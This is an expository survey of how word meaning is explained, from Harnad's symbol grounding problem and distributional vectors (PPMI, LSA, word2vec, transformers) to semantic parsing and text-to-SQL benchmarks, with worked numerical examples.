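# Word meaning from text and word meaning from sensorimotor experience

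## The two accounts of meaning and the questions that divide them

Linguists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists explain word meaning in two main ways. Some hold that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words and symbols, while others hold that it gets its meaning from perception and action, such as seeing, tasting, handling and moving. The two groups worked separately for a long time, the first mostly in linguistics and computing and the second in experimental psychology. They came into open conflict when computer programs began to learn word meanings, or something that resembles them, from large collections of text.

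### What a speaker knows about "lemon"

An adult speaker of English knows several kinds of thing about the word "lemon":

- which words go with it, such as "sour", "juice", "squeeze" and "lime";
- how a lemon looks, smells, feels and tastes;
- what a person can do with one, such as slice it or squeeze it over fish;
- which things the word applies to, so that the speaker can fetch a lemon from a bowl that also holds limes and oranges.

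The philosopher Diego Marconi divides knowledge of word meaning into two abilities. Inferential competence is the ability to relate words to one another, which lets a speaker conclude that a lemon is a fruit. Referential competence is the ability to relate words to the world, and a speaker needs it to fetch the lemon from the bowl. Calzavarini and Lieto discuss both as targets for computer models in *La modellizzazione computazionale della competenza inferenziale e della competenza referenziale*. A speaker can have one without the other. For example, someone who has only read about kumquats may know that they are small citrus fruits and still pick up the wrong thing in a shop.

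The written word "lemon" is a symbol, a token whose shape has no necessary connection with what it stands for. Xie and Alanwar (2026) observe in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* that instruments can measure an apple's colour, hardness and caloric content, but no instrument will find a property called "apple". There are small exceptions, since sound patterns constrain names slightly without supplying them. When people match the invented words "bouba" and "kiki" to a rounded and a spiky shape, about 72% of answers across 25 languages pair "bouba" with the rounded shape and "kiki" with the spiky one. In computing and logic the arbitrariness is deliberate. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad defined a symbol system as a set of arbitrary tokens and explicit rules that combine them purely by their shape. In arithmetic, for example, the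 numeral "2" looks nothing like a pair of things, but a calculator still adds correctly.

The referent of a word is the thing, event or property in the world that the word is about, and reference is the relation between the two. A word's referent is different from its meaning. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 2003), an encyclopedia entry with the same title as the earlier paper, gives the example of "Tony Blair" and "the UK's current prime minister", which then had the same referent but different meanings. Some words, such as "if", have no referent.

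A concept is the knowledge a person uses to recognise, reason about and talk about a kind of thing. *Word meaning in minds and machines* (Lake and Murphy, 2020) defends the dominant view in psychology, that a word points to a concept. In the paper's example, a woman says that she cannot come to a reception because of Fred, then explains that Fred is her dog. She doesn't mention feeding or walks, but the listener infers that Fred needs them because "dog" gives access to everything he knows about dogs.

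A theory of meaning needs both concepts and referents because they vary in different ways. Dogs are born and die every day, so the dogs alive today may all be different from those alive thirty years ago, but nobody thinks the word "dog" has changed its meaning. Concepts vary from person to person. Xie and Alanwar cite a study that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, each of whom assumed that the others shared their own.

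### The two traditions

The symbolic tradition has a statistical and a logical branch. The statistical branch is distributional semantics, the study and modelling of word meaning through the contexts in which words occur. Its central claim is that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. Davis and Yee (2021), in *Building semantic memory from embodied and distributional language experience*, give the example of "coffee", which occurs with "mug", "sip" and "brown" and resembles "tea" because the two words occur in much the same contexts. Researchers in the logical branch translate sentences into formulas. "There is a lemon on the table" becomes a formula that is true if at least one thing is both a lemon and on the table. A machine can check the formula against a database or draw conclusions from it.

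On the sensorimotor account, knowing what "coffee" means is being able to partly recreate the brain states that go with seeing, smelling, touching and drinking coffee. The word gets its meaning from that experience, and its ties to other words are secondary. Davis and Yee trace the idea to John Locke, who argued in 1689 that people build their knowledge of things from elementary perceptions.

Putting the statistical and logical branches under one heading is convenient but a little rough. Glenberg and Robertson (2000), in *Symbol Grounding and Meaning*, group them because they hold that in both, meaning arises from relations among symbols that have only an arbitrary link to the world. Yet the formal linguists who developed the logical approach insist that language is about the world. For them the meaning of "dog" is, to a first approximation, the set of all dogs, which they extend to the dogs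 in every possible situation to account for talk about imaginary ones. Lake and Murphy point out that no speaker could carry such sets in the head. A computer does not carry them either. It has a symbol, and somebody has to specify which things the symbol stands for. The statistical branch does not fit the description exactly either, because a distributional model represents a word as a list of numbers determined by patterns of use, and these are not arbitrary in the way that the word's shape is. *Could the Road to Grounded, Neuro-symbolic AI be Paved with Words-as-Classifiers?* (2025) instead counts three theories, formal, distributional and grounded, and proposes a way to combine them.

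### Harnad's dictionary

The best-known argument against a purely symbolic account comes from Harnad's 1990 paper, which also discusses John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about whether following rules for symbols amounts to understanding them. Harnad asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese using only a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. The learner looks up a word and finds a definition made up of more Chinese characters. Looking those up leads only to more characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them stands for.

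Harnad considered learning Chinese from the dictionary difficult but not hopeless for someone who already speaks a language. Cryptologists have done something very similar with ancient scripts. They count how often signs occur and guess what the writers were likely to write about, drawing on their first language and a lifetime of experience. A second-language learner could similarly reason that the Chinese dictionary must have an entry for water, and that its definition should share characters with the entries for rivers and rain.

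A learner with no first language has no word for water and no knowledge of rivers that they could match to a pattern of characters, so they have no basis for guessing what the characters mean. Harnad thought that learning Chinese as a first language from the dictionary was impossible, even with the whole of Chinese literature added. This is the version that counts against the theory that the mind is a symbol system, since a purely symbolic mind would have no earlier language to fall back on.

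Later retellings sometimes blur the difference. Glenberg and Robertson describe a traveller who lands in a foreign country and tries to read an airport sign with a dictionary in the local language. They conclude that the traveller will never work out what any of the words mean. That conclusion is too strong for their example, because adult travellers know what airports are and what signs in them are usually for, which puts them in the cryptologist's position.

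Defenders of the symbolic theory, including the philosopher Jerry Fodor, replied that symbols get their meaning when the system is connected to the world in the right way. Harnad did not dispute this, but he argued that finding the right way is nearly the whole problem and takes more than plugging in a camera. He proposed tying a basic set of words to perception and deriving the meanings of other words from those.

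The argument appeals to intuition, as Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) acknowledge in *The Vector Grounding Problem* when they call it a powerful "intuition pump". It makes a convincing case that a definition helps only a reader who already knows some of the words in it. It is less convincing on the claim about literature, which Harnad made in a footnote. Besides definitions, a large body of text contains stories, recipes, measurements, quarrels and instructions, and in 1990 nobody could test how much a learner could recover from the patterns in all of it.

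Language models have since come close to providing that test. A language model is a program that uses the text so far to estimate how probable each possible next word or piece of a word is. During training, it compares its estimates with what actually came next and adjusts its internal numbers to improve them. Text-only models are trained only on text, while multimodal models are also trained on images, sound or other sensory data. Most multimodal models convert this data into units that their language component can process in the same way as words.

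A text-only model begins training with no first language, so it is in roughly the position of Harnad's second learner, but with a library instead of a dictionary. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) conceded that nobody could honestly claim to have expected what ChatGPT can do. He still maintains that it does not understand, because it lacks direct sensorimotor grounding, which is a connection through perception and action between words and what they stand for.

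### Three separate questions

If fluent performance does not count against Harnad's conclusion, it is hard to say what would, partly because people who argue about "meaning" are often answering different questions.

One question is how people's minds and brains represent word meanings, and answering it takes experiments on people. Lake and Murphy, who call this topic psychological semantics, list what an answer has to explain: people describe what they see, choose words to suit their goals, follow instructions, make sense of new combinations such as "apartment dog", and change their beliefs when someone tells them that dolphins are mammals.

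Another question is how much information about meaning text contains, and how much of it a person or a machine can extract. Researchers can test this by comparing the answers of text-only models with human judgements, or by asking people born blind about things they know only from language.

The remaining question, studied mostly by philosophers, is what makes a word refer to something. Putnam (1970), in *Is Semantics Possible?*, attacked the traditional theory that the meaning of "lemon" is a list of properties such as yellow peel and tart taste. A lemon that stays green through some abnormality is still a lemon. If gases in the atmosphere reacted with the peel and changed the colour of every lemon on earth, nobody would say that lemons had ceased to exist. It could even turn out that normal lemons are blue and that growers have been raising abnormal ones. For Putnam, "lemon" refers to a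 natural kind with some underlying nature, probably its chromosome structure, which is for science to discover. What speakers know about lemons therefore does not determine which things are lemons. Xie and Alanwar retell a later example of Putnam's, in which people who cannot tell elms from beeches can still use the word "elm" correctly because they can rely on experts in their community to distinguish the two trees.

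Evidence on any one of these questions leaves the other two open. If brain scans showed activity in taste areas whenever people read the word "lemon", that would be evidence about how people represent the word, but it would not show that text lacks information about taste. A reader of cookery books can learn a good deal about sourness. If a text-only model matched human judgements about lemons on every test, that would show the information is available in text, but people might still acquire and store it quite differently. Lake and Murphy note that few researchers would object to an accurate translation program on the grounds that it works differently from human translators. Similarly, Harnad wrote in 1990 that symbol grounding is strictly a problem for theories of the mind. An automated dictionary can do its job without having meanings of its own.

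Reference is independent of how much a speaker or a model knows. The speaker who confuses elms with beeches still refers to elms. A model might produce only true sentences about lemons, and a critic could still ask whether those sentences are about lemons for the model or only for its readers. Adding perception does not obviously answer this question. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that sensorimotor grounding ties one internal state to another, for example a word to a stored image of a lemon, which leaves open what makes the image about lemons. They use a separate term, referential grounding, for whatever makes a word or an internal state about something in the world, whether through perception or another route.

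Harnad's definitions do not allow for this gap. In the encyclopedia entry, Harnad defines grounding as the capacity to pick out the referents of one's symbols, and holds that only a system that can sense and act can have this capacity. On that definition, a text-only model is ungrounded however well it performs, and no test in words could show otherwise. Some of the dispute is thus about what to call "grounding". Coelho Mollo and Millière find five uses of the term in the literature, including one for how people in a conversation make sure they have understood each other. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes between perceptual contact with the world, reliable channels of information about it, and participation in a community whose members ask for and give reasons.

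The definitions do not account for all of the disagreement, though. Putnam's cases give good reason to doubt that a speaker must be able to pick out a referent to refer to it. Coelho Mollo and Millière go further, arguing that neither a body nor sensory input is necessary or sufficient for reference. They make no such claim about understanding. On their view, a model's internal states could be about lemons, but that alone would probably not be enough for the model to understand the word "lemon".

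## How word meanings are computed from patterns in text

The linguists who supplied the central idea of distributional semantics worked in the 1950s, and they disagreed about how much of meaning it covers.

### Harris and Firth

In 1954 the American linguist Zellig Harris compared the words "oculist", "eye-doctor" and "lawyer". The first two occur in almost the same surroundings, near words such as "eye" and "examined", while "oculist" and "lawyer" have only some surroundings in common. Harris proposed that the difference in meaning between two words corresponds "roughly to the amount of difference in their environments". In *Embeddings*, a textbook chapter on word vectors, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call this link between use and meaning the distributional hypothesis and credit it to several linguists of the 1950s, including J. R. Firth in Britain. Firth's 1957 sentence "You shall know a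 word by the company it keeps" became the field's slogan.

Brunila and LaViolette (2022) read Harris and Firth closely in *What company do words keep?* and found that the two meant different things by the distributional hypothesis. Harris wanted to describe the patterns of a language without appealing to anything outside it. He knew that words can appear in the same context and still differ in meaning. He gave the example of "bumped into a pole", which a speaker can say after a minor accident or after meeting a Polish person by chance.

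Firth considered a word's habitual neighbours only one part of its meaning. He took the idea of a "context of situation" from the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski, for whom he had worked. This context includes who is speaking, what they are doing, which objects are involved and what effect the words have. Firth's student T. F. Mitchell used the idea to study the language of buying and selling in Libyan markets, where the relevant context included the traders' activities, attitudes and class. Firth also recommended putting pictures next to definitions. Engineers who build text-only models often quote Firth, but their methods are much closer to Harris's.

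A reader can still learn a good deal about a word from its neighbours. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of "ongchoi", a word most English speakers do not know. Someone who reads that ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic and superb over rice, and that its leaves go with salty sauces, will probably guess, correctly, that it is a leafy green like spinach. But the reader already knows about garlic and spinach, just as Harnad's second-language learner already knows about rivers and rain. A program without such knowledge has to reach the same result by counting.

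### From counts to vectors

The program goes through a corpus, which is a collection of text, and counts how often each word occurs near each other word. "Near" might mean within four words on either side. Suppose that a very small corpus gives these invented counts:

| | fur | vet | engine | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 8 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| dog | 7 | 9 | 1 | 17 |
| car | 0 | 1 | 12 | 13 |
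| total | 15 | 16 | 13 | 44 |

The three counts in each row form a word vector, a list of numbers that represents the word. The vector for "cat" is (8, 6, 0). In practice, such a vector has an entry for every word in the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000 words, and most of the entries are zero.

To compare two words, the program multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results, which gives the dot product. For "cat" and "dog" this is 8 × 7 + 6 × 9 + 0 × 1 = 110. The dot product is large when two words have high counts in the same columns, but it also favours common words, because they have higher counts everywhere. The usual remedy is to divide by the lengths of the two vectors, where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is the cosine of the angle between them:

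cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| × |w|)

The vector for "cat" has length √(64 + 36) = 10, and the vector for "dog" has length √(49 + 81 + 1) ≈ 11.4, so their cosine is 110 / 114.5, or about 0.96. For "cat" and "car", the dot product is only 6 and the cosine is about 0.05. A cosine of 1 means that two words have the same proportions of neighbours and, because counts cannot be negative, a cosine of 0 means that they have no neighbours in common.

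Real text gives similar contrasts. Jurafsky and Martin use counts from Wikipedia for just three context words, "pie", "data" and "computer". The cosine of "information" with "digital" is 0.996, and with "cherry" it is 0.018. The calculation doesn't depend on what the words stand for, so replacing each distinct word in Wikipedia with its own code number would not change the cosines.

### Weighting the counts

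Raw counts give too much weight to common context words. "The" occurs near almost everything, so finding it near "cat" says little about cats. Pointwise mutual information corrects for this by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance. The positive version, PPMI, replaces negative values with zero:

PPMI(w, c) = max( log₂( P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ), 0 )

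Here P(w, c) is the share of all counts that belong to word w with context c, and P(w) and P(c) are the shares of the word and of the context. For "cat" with "fur", P(w, c) is 8/44, or 0.182, while P(w) is 14/44 and P(c) is 15/44, which multiply to 0.108. The pair occurs about 1.68 times as often as expected by chance, and the base-2 logarithm of that ratio is about 0.75 bits. "Dog" occurs once near "engine", compared with about five times expected by chance, so its score there is zero.

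Weighting every cell in this way turns "cat" into (0.75, 0.24, 0), "dog" into (0.27, 0.54, 0) and "car" into (0, 0, 1.64). The cosine of "cat" and "car" falls to zero. The cosine of "cat" and "dog" also falls, to about 0.70, because the weighting emphasizes that "cat" is more strongly associated with "fur" and "dog" with "vet". This difference affects the cosine much more with three contexts than it would with thousands.

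The measure tends to score rare context words too highly. Suppose the table had a fourth context word that occurred only once, next to "cat". Its score would be about 1.58 bits, more than twice that of "fur". A common correction is to raise the counts of context words to the power 0.75 before calculating their shares, which gives rare words a slightly larger share and so lowers their scores. *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)*, an appendix to Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, reports that this improved results on a wide range of tasks.

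### HAL and latent semantic analysis

In the 1990s psychologists began to ask whether vectors like these resemble what people know. *Producing high-dimensional semantic spaces from lexical co-occurrence* (Lund and Burgess, 1996) describes a model called the Hyperspace Analogue to Language (HAL), built from about 160 million words posted on Usenet, an early internet discussion system. HAL moves a ten-word window through the text and gives more weight to words that are closer together.

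Lund and Burgess illustrate the weighting with a five-word window and the sentence "The horse raced past the barn fell". "Barn" gets 4 points for "past", two words earlier, and 2 points for "horse", four words earlier. It gets 6 points for "the", 5 for the one directly before it and 1 for the one at the start of the sentence. HAL keeps separate counts for the words before and after, so each of its roughly 70,000 words starts with about 140,000 numbers. The 100 to 200 that vary most were enough to produce the results in the paper.

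HAL's nearest neighbours for "cardboard" were "plastic", "rubber", "glass", "thin" and "tiny". The list for "monopoly" was worse: "threat", "huge", "moral", "gun" and "large". "Road" and "street" seldom occur together, yet HAL gave them very similar vectors because they occur with the same other words. A model that only recorded which words occur together would not have captured this similarity.

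Latent semantic analysis (LSA) makes more use of indirect evidence. In *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, Landauer and Dumais (1997) wanted to explain how people know more than they seem to have been taught. They estimated that a typical American seventh grader learns 10 to 15 words a day, although the paragraphs she reads in a day should teach her fewer than three. They suggested that reading improves her knowledge of many words that are not on the page, because each new use of one word gives slight evidence about others.

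They built their model from an encyclopedia for young students. They took the opening of each of its 30,473 articles, about 150 words on average, and made a table with a row for each of 60,768 words and a column for each article. Each cell held the number of times the word occurred in the article. They took logarithms of the counts and gave less weight to words spread evenly over many articles. They then used singular value decomposition to replace the 30,473 numbers in each row with about 300, chosen to preserve as much of the table's overall pattern as possible.

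To explain why discarding numbers can help, Landauer and Dumais describe a man on a hill who estimates the distances between three houses and phones them to a friend. He says that house A is 5 units from both B and C, and that B and C are 8 units apart. He then adds that all three houses are on one straight road. The two shorter distances should therefore add up to the longest, so the friend knows that the estimates contain errors and can adjust them to 4.5, 4.5 and 9. Fitting the words into fewer dimensions similarly makes thousands of unreliable estimates consistent with one another. The gain depends on choosing a suitable number of dimensions, just as the friend's correction would make the estimates worse if the road were curved.

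Landauer and Dumais tested the model on 80 synonym questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language. Each question gives a word and four alternatives, and the model chose the alternative with the highest cosine to the given word. It scored 51.5 out of 80 (64.4%), while applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries averaged 51.6. The model's score depended heavily on the number of dimensions. After a correction for guessing, it was 13% with two or three dimensions, between 45% and 53% with around 300, and 16% with no dimension reduction.

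The result is impressive for a model that ignored word order and learned from only 4.6 million words, but it is narrow, because a synonym test only requires identifying words that are close in meaning. Landauer and Dumais interpreted it cautiously as showing that text contains much of the information needed to answer vocabulary questions, and more boldly as suggesting that people learn in roughly the same way. To support the bolder interpretation, they estimated that the model improved with each paragraph at about the same rate as schoolchildren, mostly through indirect inference. This estimate supports the bolder interpretation less strongly than the test score supports the cautious one, because quite different processes could improve at the same rate.

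### Learning vectors by prediction

HAL and LSA first count how words occur in text and then compare the results. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues introduced word2vec, a family of programs that learn vectors by predicting which words occur near each other. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) showed that a very simple network could learn good vectors with little enough computation to make training on a trillion words feasible. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) describes the aim of one version, skip-gram, as finding vectors that are good at predicting nearby words.

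Jurafsky and Martin explain the training with the phrase "a tablespoon of apricot jam". The program begins by giving every word a random vector, usually of between 50 and 1,000 numbers. It actually keeps two vectors for each word, one for its role as the target and one for its role as a neighbour. It then repeats these steps throughout the corpus:

1. Take a real pair from the text, such as "apricot" and "jam".
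2. Draw a few words at random, such as "Tolstoy" and "matrix", to serve as false neighbours of "apricot".
3. Estimate how likely each candidate is to be a real neighbour.
4. Adjust the vectors so that the estimate rises for "jam" and falls for the false neighbours.

The estimate in the third step comes from the dot product of the target vector w and the neighbour vector c, which a function σ converts into a probability:

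P(real neighbour) = σ(c · w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−c · w))

A dot product of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a dot product of 2 gives about 0.88, and a dot product of −2 gives about 0.12. The program tries to minimise its loss, a measure of error that adds up the mistakes on the real neighbour c and the false neighbours n₁ to nₖ:

L = −log σ(c · w) − Σ log σ(−nᵢ · w)

Larger mistakes lead to larger adjustments. If the program already gives "jam" a probability of 0.88, it moves the vector for "apricot" only slightly towards the one for "jam". If it gives "jam" a probability of 0.12, the move is more than seven times as large. Since "peach" also occurs near "jam" and "tablespoon", its vector moves in the same direction, and the vectors for "apricot" and "peach" end up close together even if no sentence mentions both. After training, researchers discard the guesses and keep the vectors.

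Models that predict words are closely related to models that count them. Jurafsky and Martin cite a mathematical result by Levy and Goldberg that word2vec implicitly works on a table of counts weighted much like the PPMI table above. Window size also affects both kinds of model similarly. Short windows tend to give neighbours that could replace the target word, while long ones tend to give words on the same topic. For example, the nearest neighbours of "Hogwarts" were other fictional schools, such as Sunnydale, when the window was two words on each side. When it was five, they were "Dumbledore", "Malfoy" and other words from the Harry Potter books.

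Word2vec became famous for arithmetic on its word vectors. The standard example, given in the review *Distributional Semantics* (Contreras Kallens and Christiansen, 2024), is that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" produces a vector close to "queen". Similarly, adding the vectors for "Russia" and "river" produces one close to "Volga". These examples show that some differences in meaning correspond to fairly consistent directions among the vectors. But they make the method look better than it is, because it does poorly on verbal analogies in more systematic tests.

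### A different vector in each context

HAL, LSA and word2vec each give a word one vector (a list of numbers), whatever sentence it appears in. The vector for "mouse" therefore mixes the rodent with the computer device. Transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models, give a word different vectors depending on the text around it.

A transformer also starts with a fixed vector for each word or piece of a word, and passes these vectors through a series of layers. In each layer, a step called attention uses dot products to score how relevant the other words in the passage are to a given word, then adds a weighted mixture of information from them to that word's vector. In "the cat chased a mouse", the vector for "mouse" takes in information from "cat" and "chased". In "click the left button of the mouse", it takes in information from "click" and "button". The two vectors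 for "mouse" start out the same and become more different from layer to layer.

The model learns to separate a word's senses without labels because doing so improves its predictions. Different words tend to follow "mouse" when it means the animal than when it means the device. To compute a word's vector, BERT, which is trained to fill in missing words, uses the words on both sides, while GPT models, which are trained to predict the next word, use only what comes before. A GPT model therefore computes the same vector for "mouse" in "The mouse squeaked" and "The mouse needs new batteries", and only the vectors for the later words differ.

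### What the vectors predict about people

The best-established success of distributional models is that the cosine between two words' vectors agrees with people's ratings of how similar the words are. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen report that transformer models also match human judgements of similarity between sentences and between senses of a word in different contexts. Combining a transformer's vectors for a word across many contexts into a single vector usually works better than using a vector from HAL, LSA or word2vec.

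The models also predict priming, in which people respond faster to a word if they have just seen a related one. Lund and Burgess showed people a word and then, a quarter of a second later, a string of letters, and timed how long they took to decide whether the string was a word. Distances between HAL's vectors correlated with these times about as strongly as people's similarity ratings had in an earlier study (0.31). A correlation of that size leaves most of the variation in response times unexplained.

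Models can group words into categories without being given the categories. HAL separated place names, animals and body parts, except that it put "tooth" among the animals. In 1993 Redington, Chater and Finch took 2.1 million words of speech to children and counted how often each of 150 common words occurred in each of the two positions before and the two positions after a target word. This gave each target a vector of 600 numbers. The vectors formed groups that largely matched parts of speech such as nouns and verbs. Later work on child-directed speech found smaller groups with related meanings, including one for food that also contained "playdough", which Contreras Kallens and Christiansen point out small children often eat.

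Landauer and colleagues also studied the order in which LSA learns words. They trained it on larger and larger portions of a corpus and measured how soon each word's vector settled near its final position. "Dog" and "turkey" settled early, while "electoral" and "productivity" settled only after most of the text. A later study found that this measure correlated with the age at which people learn words more closely than word frequency in print did. Evidence on whether large language models learn words in an order like children's is mixed, and one study found that different factors predict when a model and a child learn a word.

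### Where simple vectors fail

"Hot" and "cold" are opposites, but both describe soup, weather, taps and drinks, so a model that compares contexts will give them similar vectors. This happens because opposites usually share almost all of their meaning and differ on one point, as "hot" and "cold" are both about temperature. A cosine reduces the whole comparison to one number, which does not show that the single difference is the important one.

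Simple vectors also don't reliably distinguish words with similar meanings from words that are merely associated. Coffee and cups, for example, belong to the same event but have almost no features in common. SimLex-999 tests this distinction using word pairs that people rated for similarity from 0 to 10. They gave "vanish" and "disappear" 9.8, but only 3.65 to "muscle" and "bone". Contreras Kallens and Christiansen report that every distributional model before large language models did much worse on this test than on earlier tests, especially on verbs. One explanation they consider is that much of what people know about an action is how it feels to perform it, which may leave fewer traces in text than how an object looks.

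Transformers largely removed the problem of multiple senses. They also use word order, which LSA ignored, so they represent "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" differently. Current language models can identify "cold" as the opposite of "hot" and generate an explanation of why a cup is not a kind of coffee. The two vectors in each pair may still be close together, but a transformer's later layers can use the particular parts of a vector that distinguish the two words instead of relying on one overall measure of similarity. The problem with antonyms thus came from simple vectors and the cosine, and did not show that the information was missing from text.

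Other objections concern the information in the text. Critics have asked whether text statistics can predict new uses of objects, and how much they contain about colour, smell and movement. Better processing will not recover information that people never put into words, even indirectly.

### Why text statistics capture so much

Part of the explanation is that people write about the world. Cats have fur and go to the vet, and cars have engines, so those words occur together in text. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen cite several studies that found a surprising amount of overlap between the information in language and in perception. A model can learn a fact from text even if no one has stated it, as long as the fact affects what people say.

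A single sentence gives little information about what a word means, but Landauer and Dumais argue that the many weak constraints in a large body of text can combine into a strong one. They compare this to building with beams. Two beams joined by one bolt can swing freely, but three beams bolted into a triangle are rigid, even though no single joint is stronger. They therefore warn that experiments on small, artificial samples of language could miss the effect entirely.

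Contreras Kallens and Christiansen propose that the patterns come from the way languages change as each generation learns them. Forms that are hard to learn or not very useful tend to disappear, so over time language comes to fit the way people perceive, remember and communicate. A text-only model then gets some of the benefit of human bodies and senses indirectly, since the people who shaped the language had both. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen call this being "partially grounded by proxy".

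On this view, distributional models describe the shared patterns of use from which speakers learn, not the concepts of any individual speaker. The paper compares these models to a theory of aerodynamics, which can be accurate without describing how any particular aircraft works. This view directly challenges Lake and Murphy, for whom a word's meaning is the concept it points to. It also weakens the case for the bolder reading of LSA, because a model could match human judgements by learning from the same language as people without learning in the same way.

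The proposal is plausible, but the successes of word vectors are not strong evidence for it. If language merely described the world accurately, without having adapted to its speakers, text would still put "cat" near "dog" and far from "car". Contreras Kallens and Christiansen themselves call their answer tentative. The distinction between modeling a language and modeling its speakers is testable, because a model could get better at the first while getting worse at the second. In 2023, Oh and Schuler found that beyond a certain size, language models that were better at predicting text were worse at predicting how long people took to read it, apparently because they had learned to predict rare words that still slow human readers down.

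## How sentences are translated into logical formulas

The logical branch of the symbolic tradition starts from whole sentences. Its central figure is the American logician Richard Montague, who in 1970 saw "no important theoretical difference" between languages such as English and the formal languages that logicians invent. He wanted a theory of meaning to determine when a sentence is true and which other sentences follow from it. On this truth-conditional view, people understand "There is a lemon on the table" if they know what would make it true, even if they don't know whether there is one.

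The theory relies on compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a phrase comes from the meanings of its parts and the way grammar combines them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Montague Semantics* (2011), "walks" stands for the set of people who walk and "sings" for the set of people who sing, so "walks and sings" stands for the people in both sets. Anyone in both sets is in the first, so "John walks and sings" entails "John walks".

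A semantic parser is a program that translates a sentence into a logical form, a formula that a machine can evaluate or execute.

### From words to a formula

*Learning to Map Sentences to Logical Form* (Zettlemoyer and Collins, 2005) translates questions like "Which states border Texas?" into logical formulas. For each word, its grammar stores a category, which determines what the word can combine with, and a piece of the formula.

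| Word | Category | Piece of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| which | (S/(S\NP))/N | λf. λg. λx. f(x) ∧ g(x) |
| states | N | λx. state(x) |
| border | (S\NP)/NP | λx. λy. borders(y, x) |
| Texas | NP | texas |

N is a noun, NP a noun phrase and S a sentence. A forward slash means something is missing on the right, and a backslash means something is missing on the left. "Border" therefore needs a noun phrase on its right and another on its left to make a sentence. The symbol λ marks a function. For example, λx. state(x) takes anything and returns true if it is a state, so it picks out the set of states. The symbol ∧ means "and".

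The parser combines the words in three steps:

1. "Border" takes "Texas" on its right. The result is λy. borders(y, texas), which picks out whatever borders Texas.
2. "Which" takes "states" on its right. The result is λg. λx. state(x) ∧ g(x), which is still waiting for a second description, g.
3. "Which states" takes "border Texas" as that description. The result is λx. state(x) ∧ borders(x, texas).

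To get an answer, the machine runs the formula on a table of facts, such as this very incomplete one:

| | state | borders |
|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma | yes | Texas, Kansas |
| Louisiana | yes | Texas, Mississippi |
| Utah | yes | Idaho, Nevada |
| Mexico | no | Texas, Guatemala |

Utah does not border Texas and Mexico is not a state, so the answer is Oklahoma and Louisiana. New Mexico and Arkansas also border Texas, but the formula misses them because the table is incomplete. Liang (2016), in *Learning Executable Semantic Parsers for Natural Language Understanding*, considers this separation of formula and table a major advantage, because a program can interpret a question correctly without having the answer.

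The same method translates longer questions. In "What states border the state that borders the most states?", a longer formula replaces texas. This formula counts each state's neighbours and picks the state with the highest count. The rest of the formula then lists that state's neighbours.

### How parsers learn

Early parsers used hand-written rules. One, LUNAR, answered questions about moon rocks. Another, SHRDLU, worked in a simulated world of blocks and could follow an instruction to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put it into a box. Liang notes that such programs handled quite complex language but were hard to extend beyond their narrow subjects.

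Zettlemoyer and Collins instead had a program learn most of its dictionary from questions paired with formulas. The training data didn't show which word went with which part of the formula, so the program proposed every possible pairing. For "Utah borders Idaho" and borders(utah, idaho), these included "borders" as a name for Idaho. The program proposed an average of 394 dictionary entries for each training example about US geography. It then parsed the example, kept only the entries used in the highest-scoring parses that gave the right formula, adjusted the weights of the entries and repeated the process. This left about five entries per example. The process tends to remove wrong entries because an entry that happens to work for one sentence is unlikely to help with others.

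The weights matter because a sentence often has several possible parses. The program adds up the weights of the entries in each parse and converts the totals into probabilities:

P(parse) = e^(score of this parse) / sum of e^(score) over all parses

Liang illustrates this with "What is the largest prime less than 10?" and a grammar that deliberately includes a nonsense rule, which translates "largest" as "minimum". If the correct rule for "largest" has a weight of 1, the nonsense rule −1 and all the others 0, the correct parse has a probability of about 0.88 and the wrong one about 0.12.

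After training on 600 geography questions, Zettlemoyer and Collins's program produced an entirely correct formula for 79% of 280 new ones. It was right on 96% of the questions it could parse. It failed on "Through which states does the Mississippi run" because it could not connect its entries for "run" with "through" at the start of the sentence.

Writing formulas for training takes time and expertise, so researchers looked for ways to learn from answers alone. For the question about primes, the correct formula gives 7 and the nonsense formula gives 2, so knowing that the answer is 7 is enough to choose between them. The program in *Learning Dependency-Based Compositional Semantics* (Liang, Jordan and Klein, 2011) generated many candidate formulas for each question, ran them all and shifted its weights towards those that gave the right answer. Suppose that four candidates have probabilities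 of 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, and only the middle two give the right answer. The training targets are then 0, 0.8, 0.2 and 0. At first, only about 30% of the training questions had a candidate that gave the right answer, but learning from these improved the search, and the share rose to around 97%.

The program answered 87.9% of new geography questions correctly, or 91.4% when the researchers supplied one typical word for each predicate (a label such as state or borders). The best earlier system, which had learned from formulas, scored 88.9%. But a wrong formula can still give the right answer. The program learned that "sparse" refers to elevation, because Alaska is the most sparsely populated state and also has the highest point. On a second set of questions, about job adverts, close to half of the correct formulas returned no jobs, so very different formulas gave the same empty answer. Liang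 and colleagues replaced the adverts with randomly generated ones to make such coincidences unlikely.

Large language models now do much of this translation without a hand-built grammar. They take a question and a description of the database and write a query in SQL, the standard database language. XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* tests this on business databases that often have more than 1,000 columns, with queries that can exceed 100 lines. On one set of 547 questions, an older method using GPT-4o scored 2.2%, while the best system on the leaderboard at the end of May 2026 scored 90.3%. Small differences between the top systems mean little, since *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) found many mistakes in the benchmark.

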